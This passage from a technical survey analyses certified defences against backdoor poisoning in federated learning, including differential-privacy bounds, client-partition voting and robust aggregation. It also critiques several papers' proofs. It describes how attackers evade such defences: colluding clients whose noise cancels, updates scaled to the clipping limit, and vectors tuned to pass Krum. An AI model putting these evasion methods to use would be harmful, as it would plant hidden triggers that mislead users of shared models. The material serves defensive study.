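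The loss has to be bounded because an event with probability $\delta$ in the clean run may have probability zero in the poisoned run. If the loss on that event could be arbitrarily large, the event could add any amount to the clean run's average loss. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a defender has to cap it.

Suppose the cap is 5, clean training gives an average backdoor loss of 2, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.0029$. With one malicious client, the leading factor is $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$ and the bound is $1.213 - 0.009 = 1.20$. With four, the factor is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ and the bound is $0.271 - 0.019 = 0.25$. Solving the bound for $k$, the number of malicious clients, shows that an attacker must control at least five to cut the loss to a tenth of its clean value.

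A backdoor loss of 0.25 corresponds to a target probability of about 0.78, so an attack with that loss can still be very successful. But the theorem holds for any bounded measure, including the attack success rate, for which the upper bound is the useful one. If cleanly trained models assign the target label to 1% of triggered inputs, the same settings yield the following guarantees.

| Malicious clients | Average backdoor loss at least | Average attack success at most |
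|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 10.2% |

If attack success averages 10.2% across training runs, at most about a fifth of them can produce a model with attack success above 50%. The bound depends heavily on the attack success of clean models. If they already give the target label to 10% of triggered inputs, four malicious clients could raise attack success to 77%. The server cannot measure this clean value during a real training run, since it doesn't know the trigger and its clients' data may be poisoned.

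Xie and colleagues list loss bounds $\bar C$ of 0.5 for MNIST and 0.2 for CIFAR-10 in their user-level tests. If the loss is cross-entropy, these bounds are too low to show that an attack fails. A two-class model stops choosing the target label only when the loss exceeds 0.69, so even a certified loss equal to the bound would be consistent with every attack succeeding.

### What the experiments certified

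The main user-level tests used two-class tasks, where guessing would be right about half the time. The text model was an LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0 or 1 | Airplane or bird | Positive or negative |
| Network | Two convolutional, two linear layers | Four convolutional, one linear layer | Two-layer LSTM |
| Clients in total / per round | 200 / 20 | 200 / 40 | 805 / 10 |
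| Rounds | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| $\epsilon$ that covered the most malicious clients | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy at about that $\epsilon$ | 97.4% | 64.4% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy without noise | 99.7% | 81.9% | 64.3% |

On MNIST, the certificate at $\epsilon = 0.63$ covered about four malicious clients, though another passage in the paper gives about five at $\epsilon \approx 0.4$. For CIFAR-10, the network was pretrained on CIFAR-100 without noise, so the one private round only fine-tuned it. The certificates covered fewer malicious clients when the honest clients held very different data, because the models were less confident.

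A second CIFAR-10 test measured certified accuracy for fixed numbers of attackers. It averaged predictions over 100 trained models, which probably explains why ordinary accuracy is higher than in the table above.

| $\epsilon$ | Accuracy without attack | Certified, 2 malicious | Certified, 3 malicious | Certified, 5 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 88.05% | 17.65% | 1.40% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 87.35% | 28.15% | 4.30% | 0% |
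| 0.53 | 86.45% | 37.75% | 11.45% | 0% |
| 0.32 | 85.20% | 48.50% | 21.85% | 0.35% |

The models did much better against the attacks that Xie and colleagues ran than their certificates guaranteed. When ten malicious clients scaled their backdoor updates by 100, plain FedAvg fell to 51.17% accuracy, while the private models stayed above 84%. Six robust aggregation rules, which have no such certificate, also withstood this attack. The gap between certified and measured accuracy could mean that the bounds are loose or that stronger attacks exist. The loss theorem's lower bounds were close to the measured results with few attackers, but the gap widened as more joined.

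The sample-level privacy tests used ten clients, all of which added the prescribed noise. At $\epsilon \approx 0.4$ on MNIST, the certificate covered about 12 poisoned examples. The user-level certificate covered about five whole clients at a similar $\epsilon$. Xie and colleagues equate this to roughly 1,250 examples, but splitting MNIST's 12,665 training images of 0s and 1s evenly would give about 320.

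Estimating the average confidences took 1,000 trained models for certified accuracy and 100 for the loss bounds. Even with 1,000 models, allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence lowers $F_A$ by 0.048 and raises $F_B$ by the same amount. On the tweets, a simulated round took about six seconds, so 1,000 three-round runs would take around five hours. In a real federation, the clients would have to take part in 1,000 separate training runs. Releasing all these models would also weaken privacy, because the privacy loss from each one adds to the total.

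### Covering the trigger at test time

These theorems compare clean and poisoned models on the same test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) adds noise to both training and the test input, and compares a clean model on a clean input with a poisoned model on a triggered one.

A procedure satisfies many pairs $(\epsilon,\delta)$, because a larger $\epsilon$ allows a smaller $\delta$. Its privacy profile $\delta(\epsilon)$ gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\epsilon$, including negative ones. The paper proves that this curve contains the same information as the best possible statistical test for distinguishing the two runs. The whole curve gives stronger certificates than a single pair.

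Profiles also make it possible to combine different kinds of noise. For any random result, the privacy loss is the logarithm of how much likelier that result is in one run than in the other. The losses from training and from the test input add, so software can compute the distribution of their sum numerically and convert it back into a profile. Let $p_1$ be a lower bound on the probability of the winning class and $p_2$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. The prediction is certified if

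$$\max_{\epsilon} e^{-\epsilon}\big(p_1-\delta(\epsilon)\big) + \max_{\epsilon} e^{-\epsilon}\big(1-p_2-\delta(\epsilon)\big) > 1 .$$

The first term is the lowest value the attack can push the winner to. One minus the second term is the highest value the runner-up can reach.

The paper computes the profile for $R$ added or removed training examples directly, rather than by chaining $R$ single changes. Each training step draws a random batch, which usually contains none of the changed examples and only occasionally several. The calculation uses the distribution of the number of changed examples in a batch and treats each split of $R$ into additions and removals separately.

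The experiments fine-tuned a ResNet-18 that was already pretrained on ImageNet. They used average batches of 128 and noise three times the clipping length. At these settings, the paper finds that the exact calculation is close to a simple Gaussian one. After eight passes over CIFAR-10, that approximation gives the condition

$$(0.048\,R)^2 + \Big(\frac{\ell}{s}\Big)^2 < \Big(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)}{2}\Big)^2 ,$$

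where $\ell$ is the length of the trigger at test time and $s$ the standard deviation of the noise on the input. With $p_1 = 0.95$ and $p_2 = 0.05$, the certificate covers 34 changed examples if the test input is untouched. If the attacker can also add a trigger of length 0.2 and the input noise is 0.2, it covers 27. Covering the white two-by-two patch from the CRFL example, which has length 2, at the same cost would take ten times as much input noise, enough to drown most images.

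The new accounting certified more predictions on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 than an earlier method based on Rényi divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. The joint experiments combined changes to the training set with small changes to the test image, and used either DP-SGD or deep partition aggregation, which trains separate models on parts of the data.

The paper also corrects an error in *Enhancing the Antidote* (2023), by Liu, Cullen and colleagues. Changing $r$ examples can move the sum of clipped gradients $r$ times as far as changing one, but the 2023 analysis assumed it could move the sum no further. With ten changed examples, a noise level of 3 protects only as well as a noise level of 0.3 would against the movement one example can cause, so the earlier certificates were too strong.

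The paper lists three limits. The server must train many models to estimate the class probabilities, the calculation needs $R+1$ separate cases, and the noise can reduce accuracy. All the experiments are centralised, and the certificates count training examples, not clients.

A client-level version would clip whole client updates and replace the chance of drawing an example with the much higher chance of selecting a client. If the server selects each of 100 clients with probability 0.1 in each of 100 rounds, and the noise level is again 3, the Gaussian approximation gives a tolerance of 2.7 changes at vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1. Replacing one client counts as a removal and an addition, so this tolerance covers a single malicious client and leaves little of it for a trigger at test time. The noise on the test input would work as before.

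### Attackers who fake their noise

In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in federated learning where each client adds its own sample-level noise. They found that adding the noise as required weakens a backdoor but also hides it from defences that look for unusual updates. An attacker who omits the noise has a stronger backdoor but is easier to detect.

In the RING attack, the malicious clients agree on noise vectors that sum to zero. For example, four clients can draw random vectors $z_1,\dots,z_4$, and each can subtract the average of all four from its own. Every update then looks noisy, but the noise cancels when the server adds the updates. Across four datasets and six defences, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on average.

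This is consistent with the theorems. The sample-level theorem assumes that every client adds independent noise as prescribed, and RING breaks that assumption. The user-level theorem assumes that the server clips each update and adds the noise itself, which the server in this study does not do. If it did, the user-level theorem would cover RING, because that theorem holds whatever malicious clients send.

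The study also tested attackers who do add the prescribed noise. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 5$, six such attackers among 30 clients per round reached 96.56% attack success when there was no other defence. The sample-level theorem applies here but gives no useful guarantee. Each of the 120 clients holds about 500 images on average, and each attacker poisons half of its images. With one attacker, $k\epsilon$ is about 1,250, so the bound is $e^{-1250}$ times the clean loss, which is practically zero.

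### The price in accuracy

To keep a model accurate, researchers often choose settings far outside the range where the theorems help. Li and colleagues used $\epsilon = 20$ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to preserve accuracy, and note that very small values of $\epsilon$ can make training collapse. Every client in their system adds noise, so the total is larger than when a trusted server adds it once. User-level training with a trusted server may therefore do better.

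The noise still reduces accuracy. On two-class CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues lost almost no accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.88$, about four percentage points at 0.37 and more than 17 at 0.15. For the ten-class tasks, they needed larger values of $\epsilon$ to keep reasonable accuracy, and the certificates then covered few malicious clients. In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested CRFL, which also adds noise to the whole model, and found large accuracy losses on CIFAR-10.

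Pretraining helps because the network then has less to learn during the noisy stage, but the pretrained weights must again be free of backdoors. The May 2026 experiments started from ImageNet weights, froze the statistics used to normalise the network's layers, and averaged each image's gradient over 50 augmented copies.

More clients also help, because the server divides the same noise by a larger number. A keyboard app with millions of users can tolerate noise that would ruin a model trained by 20 hospitals. However, the certificate covers an absolute number of malicious clients, not a share. If 0.1% of a million clients are malicious, covering all 1,000 at average confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 requires $\epsilon$ below about 0.001. The noise must therefore grow with the number of attackers, which cancels the benefit of having more clients.

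## Can the server's way of combining clients protect any network?

A server can change how it combines clients instead of adding noise. In voting, the server trains many separate models, each client takes part in only a few of them, and the models vote on every prediction. Robust averaging keeps a single model but replaces the average with a rule that limits outliers. Voting gives certificates for predictions, while robust averaging only bounds how far the aggregate can move, and a backdoor can often stay within that bound.

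### One vote per part of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced voting as a certified defence for centralised training. A hash function assigns each training example to one of many parts, a separate model trains on each part, and the label with the most votes wins. An inserted or deleted example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 300 of 500 models vote for "stop" and 100 for "speed limit", an attacker must switch at least 100 votes to change the result, so 99 inserted examples are not enough.

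The proof doesn't depend on the models' internals, so it applies to networks of any depth. It requires only that training be deterministic, which a fixed random seed ensures. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from a small part of the data, which probably explains most of the difference.

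*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each example to train several models. Much larger improvements may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if accurate prediction needs at least $n$ clean examples, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. If this is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

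### From examples to clients

A malicious client can poison all of its examples, which may fall into many parts. The federated version therefore divides up the clients. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, train each model with ordinary federated learning on a random subset of $k$ of the $n$ clients. If $m$ clients are malicious, the share of subsets that contain none of them is

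$$q = \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and subsets of ten, $q$ is about 0.82. The models trained on these clean subsets are exactly the ones that would exist without the attack. In the worst case, every other model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner's vote share $p_y$ then falls by $1-q$ and the runner-up's share $p_z$ rises by the same amount, so the prediction cannot change if

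$$p_y - p_z > 2(1-q).$$

In the example, the gap must exceed 0.37. Vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1 give a gap of 0.6, which would be enough even with 34 malicious clients. A unanimous vote would be enough with 66. The certificate covers anything those clients do in any round, including sending updates of unlimited length. Cao, Jia and Gong also proved that the certificate is tight, meaning that without assumptions about the training algorithm, no proof can certify against more malicious clients from the same vote shares. As with CRFL, the server can measure those shares on models that may already be poisoned.

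Training a model on every subset of clients is impractical, since even 100 clients have $1.73\times10^{13}$ subsets of ten. The server instead trains models on a random sample of subsets and uses a statistical lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes. With 500 models, Cao, Jia and Gong certified that 88% of MNIST test images would be classified correctly even if 20 of 1,000 clients were malicious.

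*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version with disjoint groups. The server assigns each client to one group by hashing its user ID, so $m$ malicious clients can change at most $m$ votes. The prediction holds as long as the winner leads by more than $2m$ votes, and this guarantee needs no statistical estimate. With 500 groups of about two clients each, this version certified 81% of MNIST images against 100 malicious clients out of 1,000. When the clients' data differed more, the best figure was 74%.

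Even a unanimous vote covers at most half as many malicious clients as there are groups, which gives the last column of this table.

| Task | Network | Clients | Groups | Most malicious clients covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 1,000 | 500 | 250 (25%) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 100 | 20 | 10 (10%) |
| Activity from phone sensors | Two hidden layers of 256 neurons | 30 | 15 | 7 (23%) |
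| Next word on Reddit | Two-layer LSTM | 80,000 | 500 | 250 (0.3%) |

Random subsets did better than disjoint groups on MNIST when there were many attackers, but they certified nothing on CIFAR-10 or the sensor data because too few models voted. Cao and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of any error across the test set. For 10,000 test images, 20 identical votes then prove only that the winning label's true share of the vote exceeds about 45%, and the method abstains unless it can prove more than half. On the sensor data, training 500 models instead of 15, each on a pair of clients, gave some certified accuracy with up to eight of the 30 clients malicious, but each client had to help train about 33 models.

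*FLCert* also reports a certified accuracy of zero for plain FedAvg and for CRFL once one client is malicious. CRFL scores zero because its certificate assumes a limit on how much attackers change their data, while the threat model in *FLCert* allows any change. With no attackers, FedAvg and CRFL were both more accurate than the voting methods.

### What the votes cost

Training hundreds of models need not take more work from the clients than training one. In the disjoint version, each client helps train only one model, and a small group's model converges quickly. On MNIST, the group models needed fewer than 100 rounds, while one model for all 1,000 clients needed about 1,000 rounds with a tenth of the clients in each, so a client takes part in about 100 rounds either way. With that much training, certified accuracy against 100 attackers was 73%, one point below the maximum.

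The larger drawback is lower accuracy, because each model is trained by only a few clients. Using more groups lets the system tolerate more attackers but makes each model's vote less accurate. The server also has to store all the models and run each of them on every input, which takes little memory and compute for a small digit classifier but a lot for a large language model.

Small groups weaken privacy as well. Voting works with plain FedAvg inside each group, so secure aggregation can still hide individual updates from the server. But in a group of two, each client can subtract its own update from the total to recover the other's.

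Unlike the noise-based certificates, this one depends on the share of malicious clients if the server keeps the group size fixed. With groups of ten and 1% of clients malicious, those clients can contaminate at most 10% of the models, whether there are a thousand clients or a million. However, a million clients in groups of ten would require 100,000 models. If the server trains only 500, the certificate can cover at most 250 malicious clients. Fake accounts count towards this limit, so the server needs some control over who registers.

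### A trigger added at test time

As with other prediction certificates, a certified triggered image keeps the label the clean models would give it, even if that label is wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states explicitly that voting covers backdoors on the assumption that the attacker cannot succeed by changing test inputs alone.

This assumption is mild for ordinary triggers. Cao and colleagues computed their backdoor certificates on images that already carried the trigger, and certified accuracy was similar to that on unmodified images. Since they count only correctly classified images, one minus this certified accuracy is an upper bound on the attack success rate. The certificate does not cover an attacker who optimises a pattern until it fools clean networks. That requires a further defence, such as adding noise to test inputs,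 which the previous section described in combination with partitioned training.

A certificate for a clean image does not apply to the same image with a trigger added. The server doesn't know the trigger, but it can count the votes on each input as it arrives and check whether the top class leads by enough to certify the prediction.

### Keeping the aggregate close to the honest mean

Unlike voting, robust averaging keeps a single shared model. It needs a non-linear rule, because one client can make any fixed linear combination equal any value it chooses. Besides the median, common rules are the trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, and Krum, which returns the update with the smallest total distance to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours.

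Proofs about such rules often use a robustness coefficient $\kappa$. If $\bar u_B$ is the mean of the honest updates and $\hat u$ is the server's aggregate, the rule has coefficient $\kappa$ when

$$\lVert \hat u - \bar u_B\rVert^2 \le \kappa .$$

A coefficient of zero means the server recovers the honest mean exactly. For comparison, when the server averages $n$ updates clipped to norm $C$, one attacker can shift the average by at most $2C/n$, so $m$ attackers can move it at most $2mC/n$ from the honest mean. For four attackers among 20 clients, that is $0.4C$.

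Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, proved a coefficient for a filter called AlignIns. The server gives each update two scores. One is the cosine of the angle between the update and the current global model. The other looks at the largest 30% of the update's entries and counts how many have the same sign as the majority of clients. The server drops updates whose scores are unusual, clips the remaining ones to their median length $c$ and averages them. If $\bar\nu$ limits the noise in honest gradients and $\bar\zeta$ the differences between honest clients, then

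$$\kappa = \Big(1+\frac{m}{n-2m}\Big)\Big(\big(\tfrac{2}{\epsilon}+1\big)(2\bar\nu+\bar\zeta) + 8c^2\Big),$$

provided that $m < n/(3+\epsilon)$ for some positive $\epsilon$ and the filter keeps at least $n-2m$ updates.

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for FedDAB. FedDAB's filter compares updates with one another and includes the signs from recent rounds. The method also adds a term to local training that makes honest updates more alike.

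The formula rules out very little. With four attackers among 20 clients, the $8c^2$ term alone makes $\kappa$ about $10.7c^2$, which allows the aggregate to be $3.3c$ from the honest mean. But the aggregate is an average of vectors no longer than $c$, so if the honest mean is also no longer than $c$, the two are always within $2c$ of each other, even if the attackers chose the entire aggregate. Clipping without a filter guarantees a distance of at most $0.4C$.

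The bound is this loose because the proof doesn't use the direction scores. It relies only on the clipping and the minimum number of surviving updates, so two different filters share a formula. Attackers may also be able to control $c$. In FedDAB's default test, six of the 20 clients are attackers, and under the theorem the filter can keep as few as eight updates, including all six malicious ones. The attackers would then determine the median length.

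AlignIns worked well in its own tests. On evenly distributed CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the clients malicious, it reduced average attack success from 61.68% to 2.21%, close to the 2.06% of a perfect filter. But one of its experiments shows that the coefficient explains little of this success. The filter drops an update when a score is more than a set number of standard deviations from the median, and the theorem requires only that this cut-off be large enough. On unevenly distributed CIFAR-10, a cut-off of 1 kept attack success at about 2% for both attacks tested. With a cut-off of 2, which satisfies the theorem more easily, attack success rose to 57% for one attack and 81% for the other. On CIFAR-100, the choice of cut-off made little difference.

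### From a distance to the honest loss

A small coefficient does have a consequence for deep networks, with no need for convexity. Suppose each honest client sends one gradient per round. Let $F$ be the average loss of the honest clients, smooth with constant $\beta$, and let the server take steps of size $\eta \le 1/\beta$. The server moves along $\nabla F + e$ instead of $\nabla F$, where $\lVert e\rVert^2 \le \kappa$. Smoothness gives

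$$F(w_{t+1}) \le F(w_t) - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\lVert\nabla F(w_t)\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\kappa .$$

Adding this up over $T$ rounds and rearranging,

$$\frac1T\sum_t \lVert\nabla F(w_t)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\,(F(w_0)-F_{\min})}{\eta T} + \kappa .$$

After enough rounds, the average squared gradient of the honest clients' loss is not much larger than $\kappa$. Training therefore approaches a flat point of that loss, up to an error that depends on $\kappa$.

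This does not bound the backdoor loss, because $F$ contains no triggered inputs. Suppose one corner pixel is black (zero) in every honest image. The weight from that pixel to the target logit has no effect on $F$, so its honest gradient is always zero. An attacker who raises the weight by 0.1 per round has added 10 after 100 rounds. A white corner pixel then raises the target logit by 10, while $F$ and its gradient are the same as without the attack.

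The median would stop this attack, since most clients send exactly zero for that weight. In a deep network, though, honest clients usually send different values for the same parameter. If those values follow a normal distribution and four of 20 clients push upwards, the median moves by about 0.3 standard deviations. That is small for one parameter, but the attackers can shift every parameter at once, which moves the combined update by about 0.3 times a typical honest client's distance from the mean.

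Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* that this matters most where the honest loss is nearly flat. Honest gradients are small there, so noise can flip some of their signs. The median can then point in the attacker's direction even though its error is small. Networks such as ResNets tend to have flat regions around their minima, and attackers who choose rare inputs make the honest loss even flatter.

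Experiments also indicate that the guarantee does not rule out backdoors. In the talk *Secure Federated Learning*, Gong showed results for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 20 of 100 clients malicious. Attack success was 96% against both the median and the trimmed mean, while ordinary accuracy stayed above 80%. On MNIST, the same rules held attack success to 2% or less. Gong lists as a limitation that these methods bound the change in parameters but not the test error.

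The FedDAB paper describes its gradient theorem as convergence at rate $1/T$, but only one term in the bound shrinks at that rate. The other terms are constants that add up to at least $34Z^2$, however many clients the filter keeps, and to more than $4{,}800Z^2$ with 14 clients. These constants alone are larger than the $Z^2$ limit that the theorem assumes for every honest client's squared gradient.

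### Errors that double every round

AlignIns and FedDAB also bound the distance $D_T$ between the attacked model after $T$ rounds and a model trained by the honest clients alone. Both proofs rely on the inequality $\lVert a+b\rVert^2 \le 2\lVert a\rVert^2 + 2\lVert b\rVert^2$, with the old gap as $a$ and the new error as $b$. Even before allowing for the honest clients' reaction, this gives a recursion of the form

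$$D_{t+1}^2 \le 2D_t^2 + r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_T^2 \le (2^T-1)\,r ,$$

where $r$ is the error added per round. The bound is $1{,}023r$ after ten rounds and about $10^{30}r$ after 100. Clipping alone does far better. If neither run moves more than $c$ per round, 100 rounds can separate them by at most $200c$.

The doubling comes from the inequality, not from training. With a learning rate of zero, neither model moves and the gap stays the same, but the recursion still doubles the squared gap.

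Xu and colleagues claim that the distance stays below a constant if the server's learning rate $\alpha_t$ decays. In their bound, the growth factor $2+3\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the smoothness constant, has the exponent $\sum_t \alpha_t^2$ instead of $T$, and this sum can stay finite. To get there, the proof uses

$$2+3\mu^2\alpha^2 \;\le\; (2+3\mu^2)^{\alpha^2},$$

and cites Bernoulli's inequality. The two sides are equal at $\alpha = 1$, but for smaller rates the inequality is false. With $\mu = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the left side is 2.75 and the right side is 1.50. The claimed constant bound does not follow.

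The bound in FedDAB's theorem still has the number of rounds, $T$, in the exponent, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it grows with $T$. They recommend a decaying learning rate, but the growth factor in their formula is $2+3\eta_g^2L_1^2$, where $\eta_g$ is the server's learning rate and $L_1$ is the smoothness constant, so it never drops below 2. To cancel the growth, the rate would have to shrink about as fast as $2^{-T}$, which would stop training almost immediately.

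A better argument works with the distance itself instead of its square. Suppose that starting from two models a distance $D$ apart, honest training produces mean updates that differ by at most $\rho D$. The triangle inequality gives

$$D_{t+1} \le (1+\alpha_t\rho)\,D_t + \alpha_t\sqrt\kappa, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_T \le \sqrt\kappa\; S\,e^{\rho S}, \qquad S = \sum_t \alpha_t .$$

This supports a version of the claim for AlignIns, since the bound stays constant if the rates have a finite sum $S$. If the rate starts at 1 and falls by 10% each round, $S = 10$. With the local step size and smoothness used in the earlier tables ($\eta\beta = 0.05$), the limit is about $16\sqrt\kappa$ for one local step per round, about $160\sqrt\kappa$ for five, and more than $10^{27}\sqrt\kappa$ for forty. The finite sum also limits the honest clients, who get the equivalent of ten full-rate rounds in total.

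### Attacks that stay within the limits

Fenaux and colleagues designed their attacks to exploit the deviations that such rules allow. *Hammer and Anvil* sorts backdoors by their deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Outlier filters and robust averaging work against large deviations. They miss small ones, but the resulting backdoors are weak, and fine-tuning the global model on a little clean data can remove them. An attacker who faces only one kind of defence can choose a deviation that it handles badly. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a server needs both kinds, and conjecture that some pair of defences works against every deviation.

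This theory consists of propositions and corollaries, but the arguments for them are informal. The paper states no conditions on the network or the trigger from which the thresholds for $\delta$ would follow. According to one corollary, every filter or robust rule removes all backdoors above some deviation. Taken literally, this is contradicted by the paper's own attack on the median of means, a rule that averages the clients in small groups and takes the median of the group averages. Two attackers among 20 clients multiplied their updates by a very large factor, and the attack succeeded 99.81% of the time. A single distance also doesn't capture the direction of an update, or small deviations that add up over many rounds.

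The attacks are stronger evidence than the theory. The attacker knows the server's rule and sees the honest updates before sending its own. If the server uses clipping, the attacker scales its update to exactly the permitted length. If the server uses Krum, all malicious clients send the same vector, which makes them one another's nearest neighbours. If Krum still rejects that vector, they search the line from it to the mean of the honest updates for the most harmful point that Krum accepts.

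Fenaux and colleagues ran only seven of their 13 attacks, including the one on their own fine-tuning method. They expect the other six defences to fail for similar reasons. AlignIns is one of those six, so they predicted its weakness to this attacker but did not test it. The table shows the tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 20 clients. Multi-Metrics filters updates by several distance measures.

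| Defence | Attackers needed | Attack success | Attackers needed after adding fine-tuning | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1 | 90.49% | 4 | 67.86% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.34% | More than 8 | 26.87% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.81% | 2 | 84.73% |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 99.81% | 2 | 94.26% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.61% | More than 8 | 13.66% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.86% | More than 8 | 35.51% |
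| Fine-tuning alone | 1 | 87.47% | | |

"More than 8" means that attack success stayed below 50% even with eight attackers, the most tested. This standard is generous, because at 35.51% over a third of triggered images still get the target label. The three surviving combinations also worked on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 and on MNIST. They require the server to hold 2,000 clean images, about as many as one client has. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% to 80%, compared with 83% to 85% for the undefended models.

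The tests also did not use attacks designed for the combinations. Fenaux and colleagues argue that an optimal attack on the first defence is also optimal against the pair, so they reused the same attacks. Their argument depends on the informal theory, and they found the attacks by heuristic search, which does not prove them optimal. An attacker could instead train a backdoor to survive the fine-tuning.

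Clipping, the first row of the table, has the smallest proved coefficient discussed here. It limits one attacker among 20 to moving the aggregate at most $0.1C$ from the honest mean, but the attacker still planted a backdoor that worked 90% of the time. Proving that a rule keeps the aggregate close to the honest mean is therefore not enough to show that the rule prevents backdoors.

The distance can still be used in a proof like CRFL's, but the proof would again require too much noise. At vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1, with four attackers among 20 clients, clipping would need noise of $0.44C$ on every parameter. In a ResNet-18, that noise forms a vector almost 1,500 times longer than any client's clipped update.

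Voting among separately trained models doesn't need this noise, but 20 clients are also too few for it. With ten groups of two, four attackers can change four votes, so the result is guaranteed only if the winner leads by more than eight votes out of ten. With 20 groups of one, that lead is easier to reach, but each model learns from a single client, so the training is no longer federated.

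## What happens to a guarantee when clients augment their data?

Image classifiers rarely train on the stored pictures alone. Each time a client trains on a picture, the client's software may first mirror the picture, shift it by a few pixels, change its brightness or blend it with another picture. This is called data augmentation, and it usually makes the model more accurate on new images.

FLIP also uses the term "augmented dataset", but for clean images that honest clients have stamped with reconstructed triggers. This augmentation is the defence itself, so the proof has to describe it correctly. Ordinary augmentation changes the training data that the proofs are about, even though it isn't a defence.

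### Stamping in the algorithm and in the proof

FLIP's algorithm stamps an image $x$ with a mask $m$ and a pattern $\delta$, pixel by pixel:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\delta .$$

Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces the image. The proof uses $x + \delta$ instead, which adds the same vector to every image. But the algorithm's shift is $x' - x = m(\delta - x)$, which depends on the image. Take two images of four pixels and a trigger that turns the last pixel white:

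| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Stamped pixels | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 |
| Shift | 0, 0, 0, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2 |

Adding A's shift to B would give the last pixel a value of 1.7, which is impossible if pixels run from 0 to 1. On MNIST, the difference hardly matters for a trigger in a corner, because almost all the images have black corners. It matters more for the photographs in CIFAR-10.

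Most of the linear proof still holds, because its formula for the logit changes takes the stamped images as given, however the client made them. Theorem 2, however, assumes a single reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ for all images. This assumption holds if the client finds the mask exactly and gets only the pattern wrong, because the error is then $m(\delta' - \delta)$ for every image, where $\delta'$ is the reconstructed pattern. But if the client finds a mask of 0.8 instead of 1, the last pixel becomes 0.82 in A and 0.96 in B, so the errors differ (0.18 and 0.04). A proof could use the largest error over all images, but this would not fix Theorem 2, because its condition on $\varepsilon$ is vacuous.

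Some triggers don't fit either formula. A warped trigger bends the image slightly, moving pixels instead of replacing them. An input-dependent trigger uses a different pattern for each image. A semantic trigger is a natural feature, such as the racing stripes in the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, and a version of the photograph without it may not exist. Zhang and colleagues leave three other kinds to future work: reflections, composites of features from existing classes, and triggers defined in a network's feature space. Theorem 1 still bounds the change in loss on any of these inputs, but the proof doesn't show that a client searching for a patch would find a useful substitute.

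### How good does the reconstruction have to be?

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of trigger quality by changing what the honest clients stamp. The test used the single-shot attack on CIFAR-10.

| Pattern stamped by honest clients | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 80.46% | 77.52% |
| Random white shapes | 81.72% | 77.89% |
| Random coloured shapes | 80.99% | 78.65% |
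| Reconstructed trigger | 7.83% | 73.41% |
| True trigger | 2.64% | 76.98% |

Training against the reconstructed trigger gives most of the protection that training against the true trigger does. But it lowers accuracy by about four points, while the true trigger lowers it by half a point. One possible reason is that FLIP trains against many reconstructed patterns, most of which are unrelated to the attack.

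These results are consistent with the general idea behind Theorem 2, that a better reconstruction gives a better defence. They don't test the theorem's condition, because the paper gives no reconstruction errors here either. They also don't show whether a pattern has to resemble the true trigger or only has to fool the model, since random shapes presumably do neither. The formula for a linear layer suggests that both matter, because it contains the model's prediction on each stamped image and that image's inner product with the triggered test input.

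### Flips and crops

In the linear proof an image is a row vector, and mirroring it only reorders the entries. This is the same as multiplying by a matrix $A$, so

$$(x+\delta)A = xA + \delta A .$$

The result is an augmented image plus an augmented trigger. A crop with zero padding, which shifts the image and fills the gap with black, also has this form, as does blacking out a random square. The linear-layer formula then becomes an average over the random choice of $A$:

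$$\mathbb E[a] = \eta \sum_j \mathbb E_A\Big[(x \cdot z_jA)\,\big(q_j - p(z_jA)\big)\Big].$$

The average has to include the softmax term. Computing the probabilities once for an average image would give a different number, because softmax is not linear.

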